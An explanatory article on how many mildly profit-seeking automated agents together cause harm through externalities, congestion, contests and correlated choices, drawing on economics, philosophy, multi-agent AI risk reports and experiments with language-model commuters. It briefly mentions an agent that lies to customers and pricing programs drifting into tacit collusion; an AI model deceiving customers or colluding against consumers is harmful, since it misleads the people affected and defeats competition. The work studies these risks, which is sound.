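# Harms from many mildly profit-seeking agents acting at once

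## What the problem is, and the ideas needed to follow it

When many automated programs each try to earn a little money in the same place, the people around them can lose more than the programs' owners gain. In a typical case, a shop sets up a program to email offers, which bring in a few sales and don't much bother anyone who receives them. Then a thousand other shops do the same to the same customers. No owner means any harm or needs to break a rule, but email becomes less useful to everyone who relies on it. The same pattern can also occur in web traffic, search results, advertising and trading. Economists have long studied similar problems, such as air pollution and overgrazing. Software makes such problems easier to create because adding another participant can be as simple as copying a program, which costs almost nothing.

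### Agents, principals and mild profit-seeking

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. It can be a trading rule a few lines long or a system that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and that can, with the right software around it, browse websites, write messages and place orders. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a narrower sense in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They discuss only language-model systems that repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result, though they grant that chess engines and rule-based automation also run in loops. The wider sense suits this subject better because a reader loses the same few seconds to an email whether a crude script or an advanced model wrote it.

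The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts: in the email case, the shop's owner.

A mildly profit-seeking agent pursues modest earnings by ordinary means and does not aim to harm anyone or dominate a market. This definition excludes fraud, such as selling goods that do not exist, and sabotage, such as knocking a competitor's website offline, because those do serious harm even when only one agent does them. It also excludes any agent big enough to swamp a service or move a market alone. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) quote an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. That falls well outside the definition, because few sellers manage a tenfold return that fast by ordinary means.

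To count as mildly profit-seeking, an agent must act mildly, not only have an owner who asked for mild profit-seeking. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI system to writing a contract. Neither instructions nor contracts can cover every case in advance, so the designer cannot be sure what the system is optimising. An owner might ask for a little extra income and get an agent that lies to customers. That problem is real, but it is separate from the harms caused by many agents that do act mildly.

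### The economics in brief

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who had no part in the decision, and that the actor does not bear or receive. A neighbour who runs a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning gets a clean drive but wakes other people on the street. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, notes that such effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. Many mildly profit-seeking agents acting at once blur that distinction, because a tiny effect repeated a million times can add up to a large one.

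The economist Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s for a tax equal to the harm an action does to others, which economists call a Pigouvian price. In 1960, Ronald Coase treated the conflict as symmetrical, because silencing a leaf blower to spare one neighbour also harms the neighbour who uses it. He argued that if bargaining were easy, the two sides would find the most productive arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. In practice bargaining takes time and information, so it matters which side the law favours.

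A pecuniary externality is an effect on others that works only through prices. When a second bakery opens and the first has to cut its prices, the first baker loses money, but the customers gain it. Some complaints about automated sellers concern such effects, which should not be counted as harm to society as a whole. These effects can even benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI shoppers misjudge what their owners want, the mistakes change the pattern of demand, and prices fall by enough that consumers can be better off despite the mistakes.

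A commons is a resource, such as an office fridge, that is open to many users and that each user depletes or degrades for the others. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that sensible individual choices add up to ruin, because each user collects the whole gain from taking more but bears only a share of the damage. Elinor Ostrom answered that commons can last under the right institutions, including monitoring, enforceable quotas, and penalties that start small and grow.

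Congestion is the loss of speed or quality that users of a limited resource impose on one another as use approaches capacity, as on a road at rush hour. Johnson (2026) writes in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that AI agents now compete for such resources, including vehicle-charging slots and bandwidth. Each agent in Johnson's set-up must decide at every step whether to try for the resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others are trying. A shop's email program runs with much the same information missing. Hadfield and Koh leave open a related question, whether agents that search for jobs or partners on people's behalf could make search so easy that the resulting congestion cancels the benefits.

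A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. This makes it stable, but it can still be a bad outcome. For example, when everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if all had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 shops each run an agent that sends each of the same 500 people one message a day. A message costs 0.1 cents to send and brings in 2 cents on average, since most recipients ignore it and a few buy. Each message takes 5 seconds of the recipient's time. At 18 dollars an hour, or half a cent a second, that time is worth 2.5 cents.

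| | One message | One shop, per day | All 1,000 shops, per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's earnings | 2.0 cents | $10.00 | $10,000 |
| Cost of sending | 0.1 cents | $0.50 | $500 |
| Sender's profit | 1.9 cents | $9.50 | $9,500 |
| Readers' time | 2.5 cents | $12.50 | $12,500 |
| Balance | −0.6 cents | −$3.00 | −$3,000 |

Each shop makes a profit every day, but together the shops and their readers lose 3,000 dollars a day. The shops' accounts leave out the cost of the readers' time, so that cost is an externality in the strict sense.

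If one shop's owner feels bad about this and switches the agent off, the shop gives up $9.50 a day. Each reader gets back 5 seconds of the 83 minutes that a thousand messages take, and probably does not notice. Sending is the better choice for each shop whatever the other 999 do, so all of them sending is a Nash equilibrium. A Pigouvian price of 2.5 cents a message would make sending unprofitable, because the profit on each message is only 1.9 cents.

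In theory, a bargain of the kind Coase described could also make all 1,500 parties better off. If every reader paid the shops $22 a day to stop, each reader would save $25 worth of time, and each shop would receive $11 instead of $9.50. But somebody would have to organise the parties, and the payments would attract more shops.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The loss would vanish if a message took 3.8 seconds to deal with instead of 5, or if the value buyers got beyond the price they paid averaged 0.6 cents over all messages. But the table counts the whole 2 cents as new value. If half of it is profit that would otherwise have gone to one of the other shops, that half is only a transfer, and the daily loss rises to 8,000 dollars. Judging whether a crowd of agents is harmful therefore requires adding up the gains and losses, because neither its size nor people's irritation is enough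 to show harm.

The example is also simpler than most real cases because each message does the same damage however many others are sent, so a thousand shops do a thousand times the harm of one. Where there is congestion, each extra user makes things worse for all the others, so the total harm grows faster than the number of users. Formal models of overuse describe this kind of harm.

### Problems that look similar

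A single faulty agent can do great damage. In August 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a server. The firm's system stopped recording completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them again, and the firm lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) includes this case among examples of separate programs interacting badly, but it fits poorly there because the loss came from one firm's mistake, and installing the code correctly would have prevented it.

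Their case of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 comes closer. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to resell. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the prices by about 27 percent a day, until a biology textbook about flies was listed at $23,698,655.93. Neither program was faulty, although switching off either one would have ended the spiral. In the shops example, by contrast, removing any single agent would still leave $2,997 of the daily $3,000 loss.

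*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. The thousand shops can cause harm without cooperating or even knowing that the others exist. If they agreed to put their offers into one daily digest, readers would get back most of the lost time. Tacit collusion is a borderline case in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, and pricing programs can drift into it. As with the shops, nobody plans the harm, but it comes from too little competition, while the shops' readers suffer from too much.

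To an outsider, a single operator with many accounts is the hardest case to distinguish from many independent agents. In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence, for instance by flooding a reputation system with praise for itself. Reid and colleagues report an example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could find only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. If one company ran all thousand email agents, readers would lose just as much time. But that company could end the harm on its own, and a regulator or mail provider could go after it, whereas a thousand independent owners would each be making a separate, defensible decision.

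### Its place among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues, is a broad attempt to classify what can go wrong when AI agents interact. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way, as when two oncoming cars swerve to the same side of the road. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they would benefit from it. Collusion happens when agents cooperate but people wanted them to compete.

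Overuse of shared resources counts as conflict in the sense used by Hammond and colleagues, who apply the word to any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This definition doesn't require hostility. The 22-dollar bargain shows that the inbox meets the definition if the readers count as parties. Among the shops alone there is no conflict, since each earns $9.50 and would earn nothing if they all stopped. Hardin's herders differ from the shops because they ruin their own pasture. Reid and colleagues describe a software version of the herders' problem, which they call "shared resource management failure". A team of agents draws freely on a fixed daily allowance of a paid online service and exhausts it early, which stalls every agent's work, including the work of those that used little.

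Hammond and colleagues classify overuse of shared resources as a form of conflict, specifically a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. They say that profit-seeking companies might soon deploy advanced agents that use or manage common resources, such as communication networks, web services and roads, and that without governance these resources may quickly run down or become accessible only to a few powerful actors. The evidence they give alongside this forecast comes from simulations, not from networks or websites in use. By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues still found from talking to businesses that firms rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. However, consumers' agents had begun to use companies' services,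 and overuse requires no more connection than that.

Alongside the failures, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security. A few bear directly on mild profit-seekers. Network effects include the danger that many agents run on a few similar models and fail together. Selection pressures can favour the pushier agents over time. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops between fast programs, and the standard example is the 2010 stock-market crash. Emergent agency means goals or abilities that belong to a group but to none of its members. It has little to do with the inbox, because the thousand shops can cause harm through accumulation alone, which Hammond and colleagues expressly separate from emergence.

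They also argue that alignment, which means making an AI system act on its principal's values and preferences, is not enough to prevent harm once many agents interact. The email agents are a clear example, because each does exactly what its owner wants. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), an experiment in which four language-model agents draw on a shared energy reserve, uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for individually harmless actions that combine through a shared environment into avoidable public harm. Legal liability for such harm is also hard to assign. It often depends on showing that someone failed to take reasonable care, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that this test will always identify a developer or user as liable when neither intended the harm nor should have expected it.

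Many social arrangements work only because there are physical limits on how many people there are and how much each can do. For example, restaurants could take free bookings by telephone because hardly anyone would spend an afternoon ringing all of them.

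## How small effects add up to a large harm

A program can book a table at every restaurant in town within seconds. When many such programs act at once, the harm can grow in proportion to their number, as it does for the thousand shops, or much faster if they draw on something they all need.

### Overuse of a commons

Suppose a customer opens fewer marketing emails as more arrive, so each email earns less. The profit per email falls in a straight line from 2 cents when the inbox is nearly empty to nothing at 100 emails a day. The senders' combined profit is highest at 50 emails a day, which earn 1 cent each, or 50 cents in all. But nine independent senders will send 10 each, and those 90 emails earn only 0.2 cents each, or 18 cents in all, which is 36 percent of the possible profit.

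Each sender stops at ten messages because an eleventh would earn 0.18 cents but reduce the earnings from that sender's other ten by 0.02 cents each, or 0.2 cents in total. It would also cost the other eight senders a total of 1.6 cents, but the sender has no reason to count that loss.

*Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli, 2021) gives the general version. Here, use is a fraction of the level at which profit vanishes. If one user takes x and all n users together take X, that user gains x(1 − X). The group's gain, X(1 − X), is largest when X is 1/2. A user who takes slightly more earns 1 − X per extra unit but also loses x per extra unit, because what the user already takes falls in value. The user therefore stops where x = 1 − X. Since the users are identical, X = nx, so each takes 1/(n + 1) and the total is n/(n + 1). The group then gets 4n/(n +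 1)² of the largest possible gain.

| Users | Total use, as a share of the level where profit vanishes | Share of the possible gain that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 9 | 90% | 36% |
| 99 | 99% | 4% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

Total use stays below twice the best level, yet almost all of the gain disappears. *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (2019) derives the same pattern for electricity users. The users in the model waste a gain but never make a loss, because they stop when profit runs out. The model leaves out bystanders, so any harm to the customer is in addition to the wasted gain.

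One user's restraint also achieves less here than in the example of the thousand shops. If one of the nine senders stops, each of the other eight finds each message more profitable and sends about 11 instead of 10. The inbox then receives 89 messages instead of 90.

Cooperation by some of the users helps a little. Gilles and colleagues work through a case with eight users. Five of them agree on a joint level of use and commit to it before the others choose. The group is stable because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. But total use falls only from 88.9 to 87.5 percent. The five earn about 1 percent more than they would without the agreement, while the three outsiders earn 27 percent more.

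Another idea is to give every user a stake in the group's gain. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proves that no stake, however large, makes the users of this commons choose exactly the best level of use. The group's gain peaks at that level, so a slight increase in use barely reduces it and still benefits the user who makes it. Even so, if each of the nine senders gave the group's total gain the same weight as its own, use would settle at 64 percent and the group would keep 92 percent of the possible gain.

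### Contests for a fixed prize

Agents sometimes compete for a prize that their efforts do not enlarge, such as the top place in a list of search results. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent on tickets, and nobody gets a refund.

A rival who spends x while the others spend Y on a prize worth V can expect to gain Vx/(x + Y) − x. One more dollar raises the expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)² dollars, so the rival stops adding money when that figure falls to 1. With n equal rivals, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Each expects a profit of V/n², which agrees with a more general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

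When two rivals compete for a $100 prize, they spend $25 each, or $50 in all. Ten rivals spend $9 each, or $90, and a hundred spend 99 cents each, or $99. As the number of rivals grows, each agent spends less, even though none is programmed for restraint, but together they use up more of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation, and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) measures it as the ratio of expected total effort to the value of the prize. The spending is wasted only to the extent that it benefits nobody else. If rivals compete by improving their products, customers get some of the benefit.

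How much rivals waste depends on the rules of the contest as well as the number of rivals. If the odds of winning depend on the square of each rival's spending, so that a small lead counts for a lot, two rivals are enough to spend as much as the prize is worth. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a few rivals who move in turn can spend almost that much. The paper offers this as the solution to an old puzzle, which is that near-complete waste takes an unrealistically large number of players when everyone moves at once. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a large number is now less unrealistic.

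Lower set-up costs raise the number of rivals because a newcomer joins as long as the expected profit, V/n², covers the cost of setting up. For the $100 prize, a set-up cost of $25 allows two rivals, $1 allows ten, and 1 cent allows a hundred.

In each of these cases, set-up costs exactly equal the profit left after competing. Two rivals together pay $50 to set up and $50 to compete, while a hundred together pay $1 to set up and $99 to compete. The rivals as a group gain nothing either way, but cheap entry nearly doubles spending on competition, which in practice pays for messages and junk pages that other people have to deal with.

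### Why delay jumps near capacity

In the commons model, each extra unit of use lowers the value of the resource by the same amount, but in a queue each extra arrival adds more delay than the one before. If a server handles messages one at a time, and arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average delay, including handling, is 1/(capacity − arrivals). With capacity for 100 messages an hour, increasing traffic by about 4 percent, from 95 arrivals an hour to 99, raises the average delay fivefold, from 12 minutes to 60.

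| Arrivals per hour | Average delay | Extra delay for all the other messages together if one more arrives each hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99 | 60 minutes | no limit |

The delay comes from messages arriving in bunches. When several arrive together, a backlog forms, and the server can clear it only with its spare capacity, which is five messages an hour at 95 arrivals and one at 99. The server can't save unused capacity from quiet minutes for later. If messages came at even intervals and each took the same time to handle, there would be no queue below 100 an hour. Anything that makes agents act at the same moment, such as a shared model, therefore makes the delay worse. The formula describes long-run averages, so a surge of a few minutes causes less delay than the table suggests.

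The figures in the last column make it hard to certify an agent as harmless. A developer who tests an email program on a half-empty system will find that one message delays everyone else by a total of about a minute. When the system is at 95 percent of capacity, the same message delays them by a total of nearly five hours. The developer can't tell from the program's code which figure will apply.

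### Limits on each agent

A cap on each agent's output controls the total only while the number of agents stays the same. In the inbox with nine senders, a cap of about 5.6 messages each would bring the daily total down to the ideal 50. With 17 senders, the same cap would have no effect, because each would choose to send about 5.6 messages anyway. The inbox would then receive 94 messages a day, and only 21 percent of the possible gain would remain.

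A subtler approach limits how hard an agent searches for the most profitable action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such design, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of its options. The design responds to the worry that a program would try to make money on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash.

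To build a quantilizer, the designer starts with a baseline, such as the actions a person in the same job might take, weighted by how likely each is. The program ranks the actions by how well they are expected to serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original weights. With q at one tenth and a hundred equally likely marketing campaigns, it would pick one of the ten expected to make the most money.

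Each of those ten campaigns had a 1 in 100 chance under the baseline and now has a 1 in 10 chance. Since no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the expected damage is at most ten times the baseline's, even if nobody thought to measure that kind of damage. In general, the limit is 1/q times the baseline. An agent that always takes the best option has no such limit, because it may choose an action that a person would take one time in a million.

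The guarantee is only as good as the baseline. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust the baseline: people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures, but they ought not to forget mistakes they often make themselves. That seems doubtful for externalities, since marketers take up readers' time every day and leave it out of their accounts.

Taylor's bound covers a single agent, and extending it to many agents, as this paragraph does, is an inference. If each agent's damage is separate, the bounds add up. If ordinary practice does 2 cents' worth of damage, a quantilizer with q at one tenth may do up to 20 cents' worth, a thousand of them up to $200, and a million up to $200,000. The bound still holds for each agent, but it doesn't limit the total damage unless something else limits the number of agents.

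The bound can fail altogether if the damage depends on what the agents do together. Suppose 495 agents share the server described above, and under the baseline each has a 10 percent chance of sending a message in any given hour. About 50 messages arrive per hour, and the average delay is a little over a minute. Now suppose all the agents are quantilizers that pick from the better half of their options. Sending is profitable, so it falls in the better half, and its probability doubles to 20 percent. Each agent stays within its limit of twice the baseline, but 99 messages now arrive per hour and the average delay is an hour, about 50 times as long.

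The effect is starker when a disaster requires a rare combination of actions. If three agents must independently take the same 1-in-100 action, the disaster's baseline probability is one in a million. Quantilizers with q = 0.1 may each take that action 1 time in 10, which would raise the probability to one in a thousand. The increase is (1/q)³, a thousandfold instead of tenfold. A single quantilizer that chose all the agents' actions jointly would restore the tenfold bound, but someone would have to control all the agents.

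MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, where one agent chooses many times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to such settings by assuming that costs are independent, which they are not under congestion.

### Whether a negligible share counts

The owner of one email agent might say that switching it off would make no noticeable difference to anybody. A thought experiment in Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* tests this excuse. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* presents a version in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference from any single notch, but the thousand together cause excruciating pain. Parfit's original also has a thousand victims, and each torturer adds one notch for every victim, much as each shop sends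 a message to every customer.

Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of that set. One answer, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that people share responsibility for a project they knowingly join. This may apply to Parfit's torturers, but it doesn't apply to a thousand shops that have no common project.

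Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the excuse that one person's act makes no difference is factually mistaken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases don't change the number of crates ordered. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, the same as if 66 had. But if exactly 75 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the third order by not buying. A shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

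The same reasoning applies to software. If a mail provider needs another $50-a-day server for every 10,000 daily messages, one more message a day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of requiring a new server, so its expected cost is half a cent.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes this move from the average to the individual. A supply chain contains buffers, such as spare stock, and someone who knows about them may have good reason to think the next threshold is far away. If the mail provider has so much spare capacity that the chance of one message crossing the threshold is one in ten million, the expected cost of a message falls to 0.0005 cents. The objection has force, but an owner who doesn't know how busy a system is cannot assume it has spare capacity.

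The case of the torturers is harder for Kagan, because no single notch seems to trigger anything. Kagan replies that some notch must. If we ask the victim "are you in pain?" at every setting, the answer is "no" at zero and "yes" at a thousand, so it must change, or at least become less certain, between some setting and the next. That notch has made a difference to how the victim feels.

Nefsky objected in a 2011 reply to Kagan that the last small increase need not be what changes the answer. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes the comparison with a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. As someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, the display will at some point jump from 0 to 1. But once the voltage is within the meter's margin of error, the timing of the jump probably depends on a vibration or some other disturbance, not on the last tiny increase.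 Similarly, a fish population may have no exact size at which it stops being healthy, so there need not be one particular fish whose removal ruins it.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* answers that only the word "healthy" is vague. Each fish taken, or every few fish, leaves the population slightly less able to recover. In the meter case, if the disturbance is held fixed, there is still a lowest voltage at which the display would have jumped, so one of the increases mattered, even if it was not the last. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with each side. The leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but it may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter, crossing it may do no harm that counts.

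Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids the dispute about vagueness by comparing two lotteries, each with a thousand equally likely tickets. The tickets carry shocks at levels 0 to 999 in the milder lottery and 1 to 1,000 in the harsher one, so each ticket in the harsher lottery is one level higher than its counterpart. If a one-level increase never makes anyone worse off, and it is always permissible to do what is sure to leave a victim no worse off, then it is permissible to switch a victim from the milder lottery to the harsher one. But both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999, so the switch only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no shock with an equal chance of agony, which is plainly worse for the victim. At least one of the two assumptions is therefore false, and the torturer's excuse depends on both.

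Elga's argument seems decisive against the claim that tiny acts can never matter. It doesn't show that any particular act does enough harm to be wrong, and Elga sets that question aside. Nefsky thinks expected harm is the wrong way to settle it. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* gives the example of two drivers. One takes a large car out every Sunday for fun, and the other lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. A single trip by each can produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, so a calculation of expected harm must condemn both trips or neither. Nefsky finds both results implausible. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, instead proposes a duty to hold back enough of the time, which no single act need violate.

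The harm from the email agents is fairly easy to find. Each shop takes up about 42 minutes of its readers' time a day, which its owner can compare with the profit. The harm is harder to find on the shared server, because an extra message there may take up a minute or several hours of the other users' time, and the owner usually cannot tell which.

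## When many agents make the same choice

Suppose a shared server can handle 100 messages an hour, and each of 495 agents independently has a 20 percent chance of sending it a message in a given hour. The server receives 99 messages an hour on average, and the number falls within 9 of that in roughly two hours out of three. If all the agents run on one model and make the same decision every hour, the average is still 99, but the server receives no messages in about four hours out of five and 495 in each of the rest.

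### Why independent choices partly cancel

When agents decide independently, some happen to act while others hold back, so the total stays near its average. Agents that share a model, a rule or a source of information tend to make similar, or correlated, choices. These offset each other less, so the total varies more.

Variance measures how much a total varies, as the average squared distance from its mean. If n independent agents each act with probability p, the number who act has variance np(1 − p). Mori and Johnson (2026) show in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that a correlation of ρ between every pair of agents multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. When ρ is 1, all the agents make the same choice and the variance is n²p(1 − p). A typical swing is the square root of the variance, so it grows with the square root of n when agents choose independently and with n when they all choose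 the same.

The table applies the formula to agents that each act half the time.

| Agents | Typical swing if independent, as a share of all agents | If ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% | 7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.01, two agents make the same choice 50.5 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected if they chose independently. That difference is too small to notice when comparing two agents, but among a million agents it makes the swings in their combined choices a hundred times larger.

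Agents can also crowd a resource without any swings in its use. If they all settle on the same option and stay there, total use hardly varies, but it is too high every day.

### The El Farol bar and the minority game

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the classic puzzle about such choices, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. If everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. Any forecast that they all share and act on therefore turns out to be wrong.

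Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60, because whenever too many agents expected a crowd, attendance fell and the rules that had predicted a quiet night improved their accuracy records. Arthur didn't spell out what would happen if all the agents had the same rules. They would all pick the same rule, since its record would be the same for everyone, and either all 100 would come or none would.

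Challet and Zhang's 1997 paper *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* reduced the puzzle to a minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Players know only which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy lists a choice for every possible history, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ strategies. With a memory of two rounds there are only 16, so among a thousand players many must hold the same strategy and move as a crowd. With a memory of ten rounds there are more than 10³⁰⁰. *Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* explains that the fluctuations depend on how large the players' pool of strategies is compared with the number possible, and are smallest at an intermediate memory length. More memory helps at first because it gives the players more ways to differ.

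### Fifty commuters and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested language-model agents in a game of this kind. Fifty commuters choose each morning between two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone's journey takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. If a share s uses one road, the average journey takes 60 + 160(s − ½)² minutes. If each commuter chose by an independent coin flip, the expected average would be 60.8 minutes.

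Each commuter was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, running without its optional step-by-step reasoning. It saw which road it had taken on each of the last five days and how long each trip took. It also saw a traffic broadcast that was the same for everyone. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten 60-day runs for each.

| Daily broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Mean travel time |
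| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| The name of the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The name of the emptier road, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 4% | 95 minutes |

The agents did almost equally badly with no broadcast and with the warning, but for opposite reasons. Without a broadcast, nearly every agent left the road that had been jammed the day before and jammed the other one. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next day. The warning prevented the rush it predicted, but about 96 percent of the agents then stayed on one road day after day, leaving the other nearly empty. The agents often cited other drivers switching as a reason, although such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its choice.

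This crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent could save time by switching roads alone. When 47 agents use one road and 3 the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A lone switcher would be the fourth agent on the emptier road and take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. At an even split, switching alone would lengthen the trip from 60 minutes to 61.6. Unlike the thousand shops, which each do the best they can for themselves, the agents on the crowded road were failing their own principals, and a more selfish agent would have eased the jam. The jam persisted in all ten runs, even when the researchers extended them to 100 days.

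More information didn't always help. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents followed the tip. Replacing the warning with travel times halfway through a run sent almost every agent to the empty road at once, so the jam moved to that road before it eased.

### People on the same roads

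Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning. Agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. If all 20 players chose by coin flip, the expected average would be 62.0 minutes.

People did about as well as coin flips, even though many of them were fairly predictable. Throughout the session, some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so the groups stayed near balance. In contrast, 98 of the 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days when they had been warned. The comparison is loose because the people and the agents played at different times and only the people were paid.

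Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, all of them seeing the tip and the warning.

| Agents among the 20 commuters | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Everyone's mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

People increasingly took the road the agents avoided, choosing it 91 percent of the time in groups with 15 agents. They didn't need to know how many agents there were, and most didn't know. In groups where a quarter of the players were agents, people's average guess was 63 percent. With 10 agents, the average journey time for the whole group looks good, but the agents' journeys took over nine minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had been working for clients, the clients would have borne that delay.

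### How far the result holds

The warning pushed every model that Ezaki and colleagues tested toward avoiding the emptier road, except those already avoiding it. The size of the effect varied a great deal. The warning added about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither population settled on one road. Both had leaned away from the emptier road even without the warning.

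Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini. In a comparison over five runs, its average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes without reasoning to 70.0 with a little and 74.7 with a medium amount. But reasoning hurt a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Without reasoning, it never locked onto one road. At its default reasoning setting, it did so in all ten runs, including the five with no warning, and averaged around 90 minutes. Perhaps every copy inferred, even without the warning, that others might follow the tip.

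The wording of the warning also matters. One of two alternative phrasings produced a milder jam of 83 minutes. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. The experiment shows that a single shared sentence can cause a severe and lasting jam, but the 95-minute figure comes from one model and one set-up.

### Scarce capacity and smarter agents

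The roads had room for every agent if they spread out, but the agents Johnson studied must sometimes go without. Seven agents compete for a resource that can serve between one and six of them, and it overloads when more try to use it than it can serve.

The agents run on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each model receives only the number of agents that tried in each recent round, written as a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4", and predicts the next digit. Separate code turns the prediction into the probability that the agent tries. Each agent also has a setting that makes it follow the prediction or do the opposite, and in the more sophisticated populations this setting changes as the agent succeeds or fails.

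The results depended on the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, C/N. When C/N was below about 0.5, the more sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than agents flipping independent coins. When it was above about 0.6, populations with diverse models and learning almost never overloaded it. The crossover appeared with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

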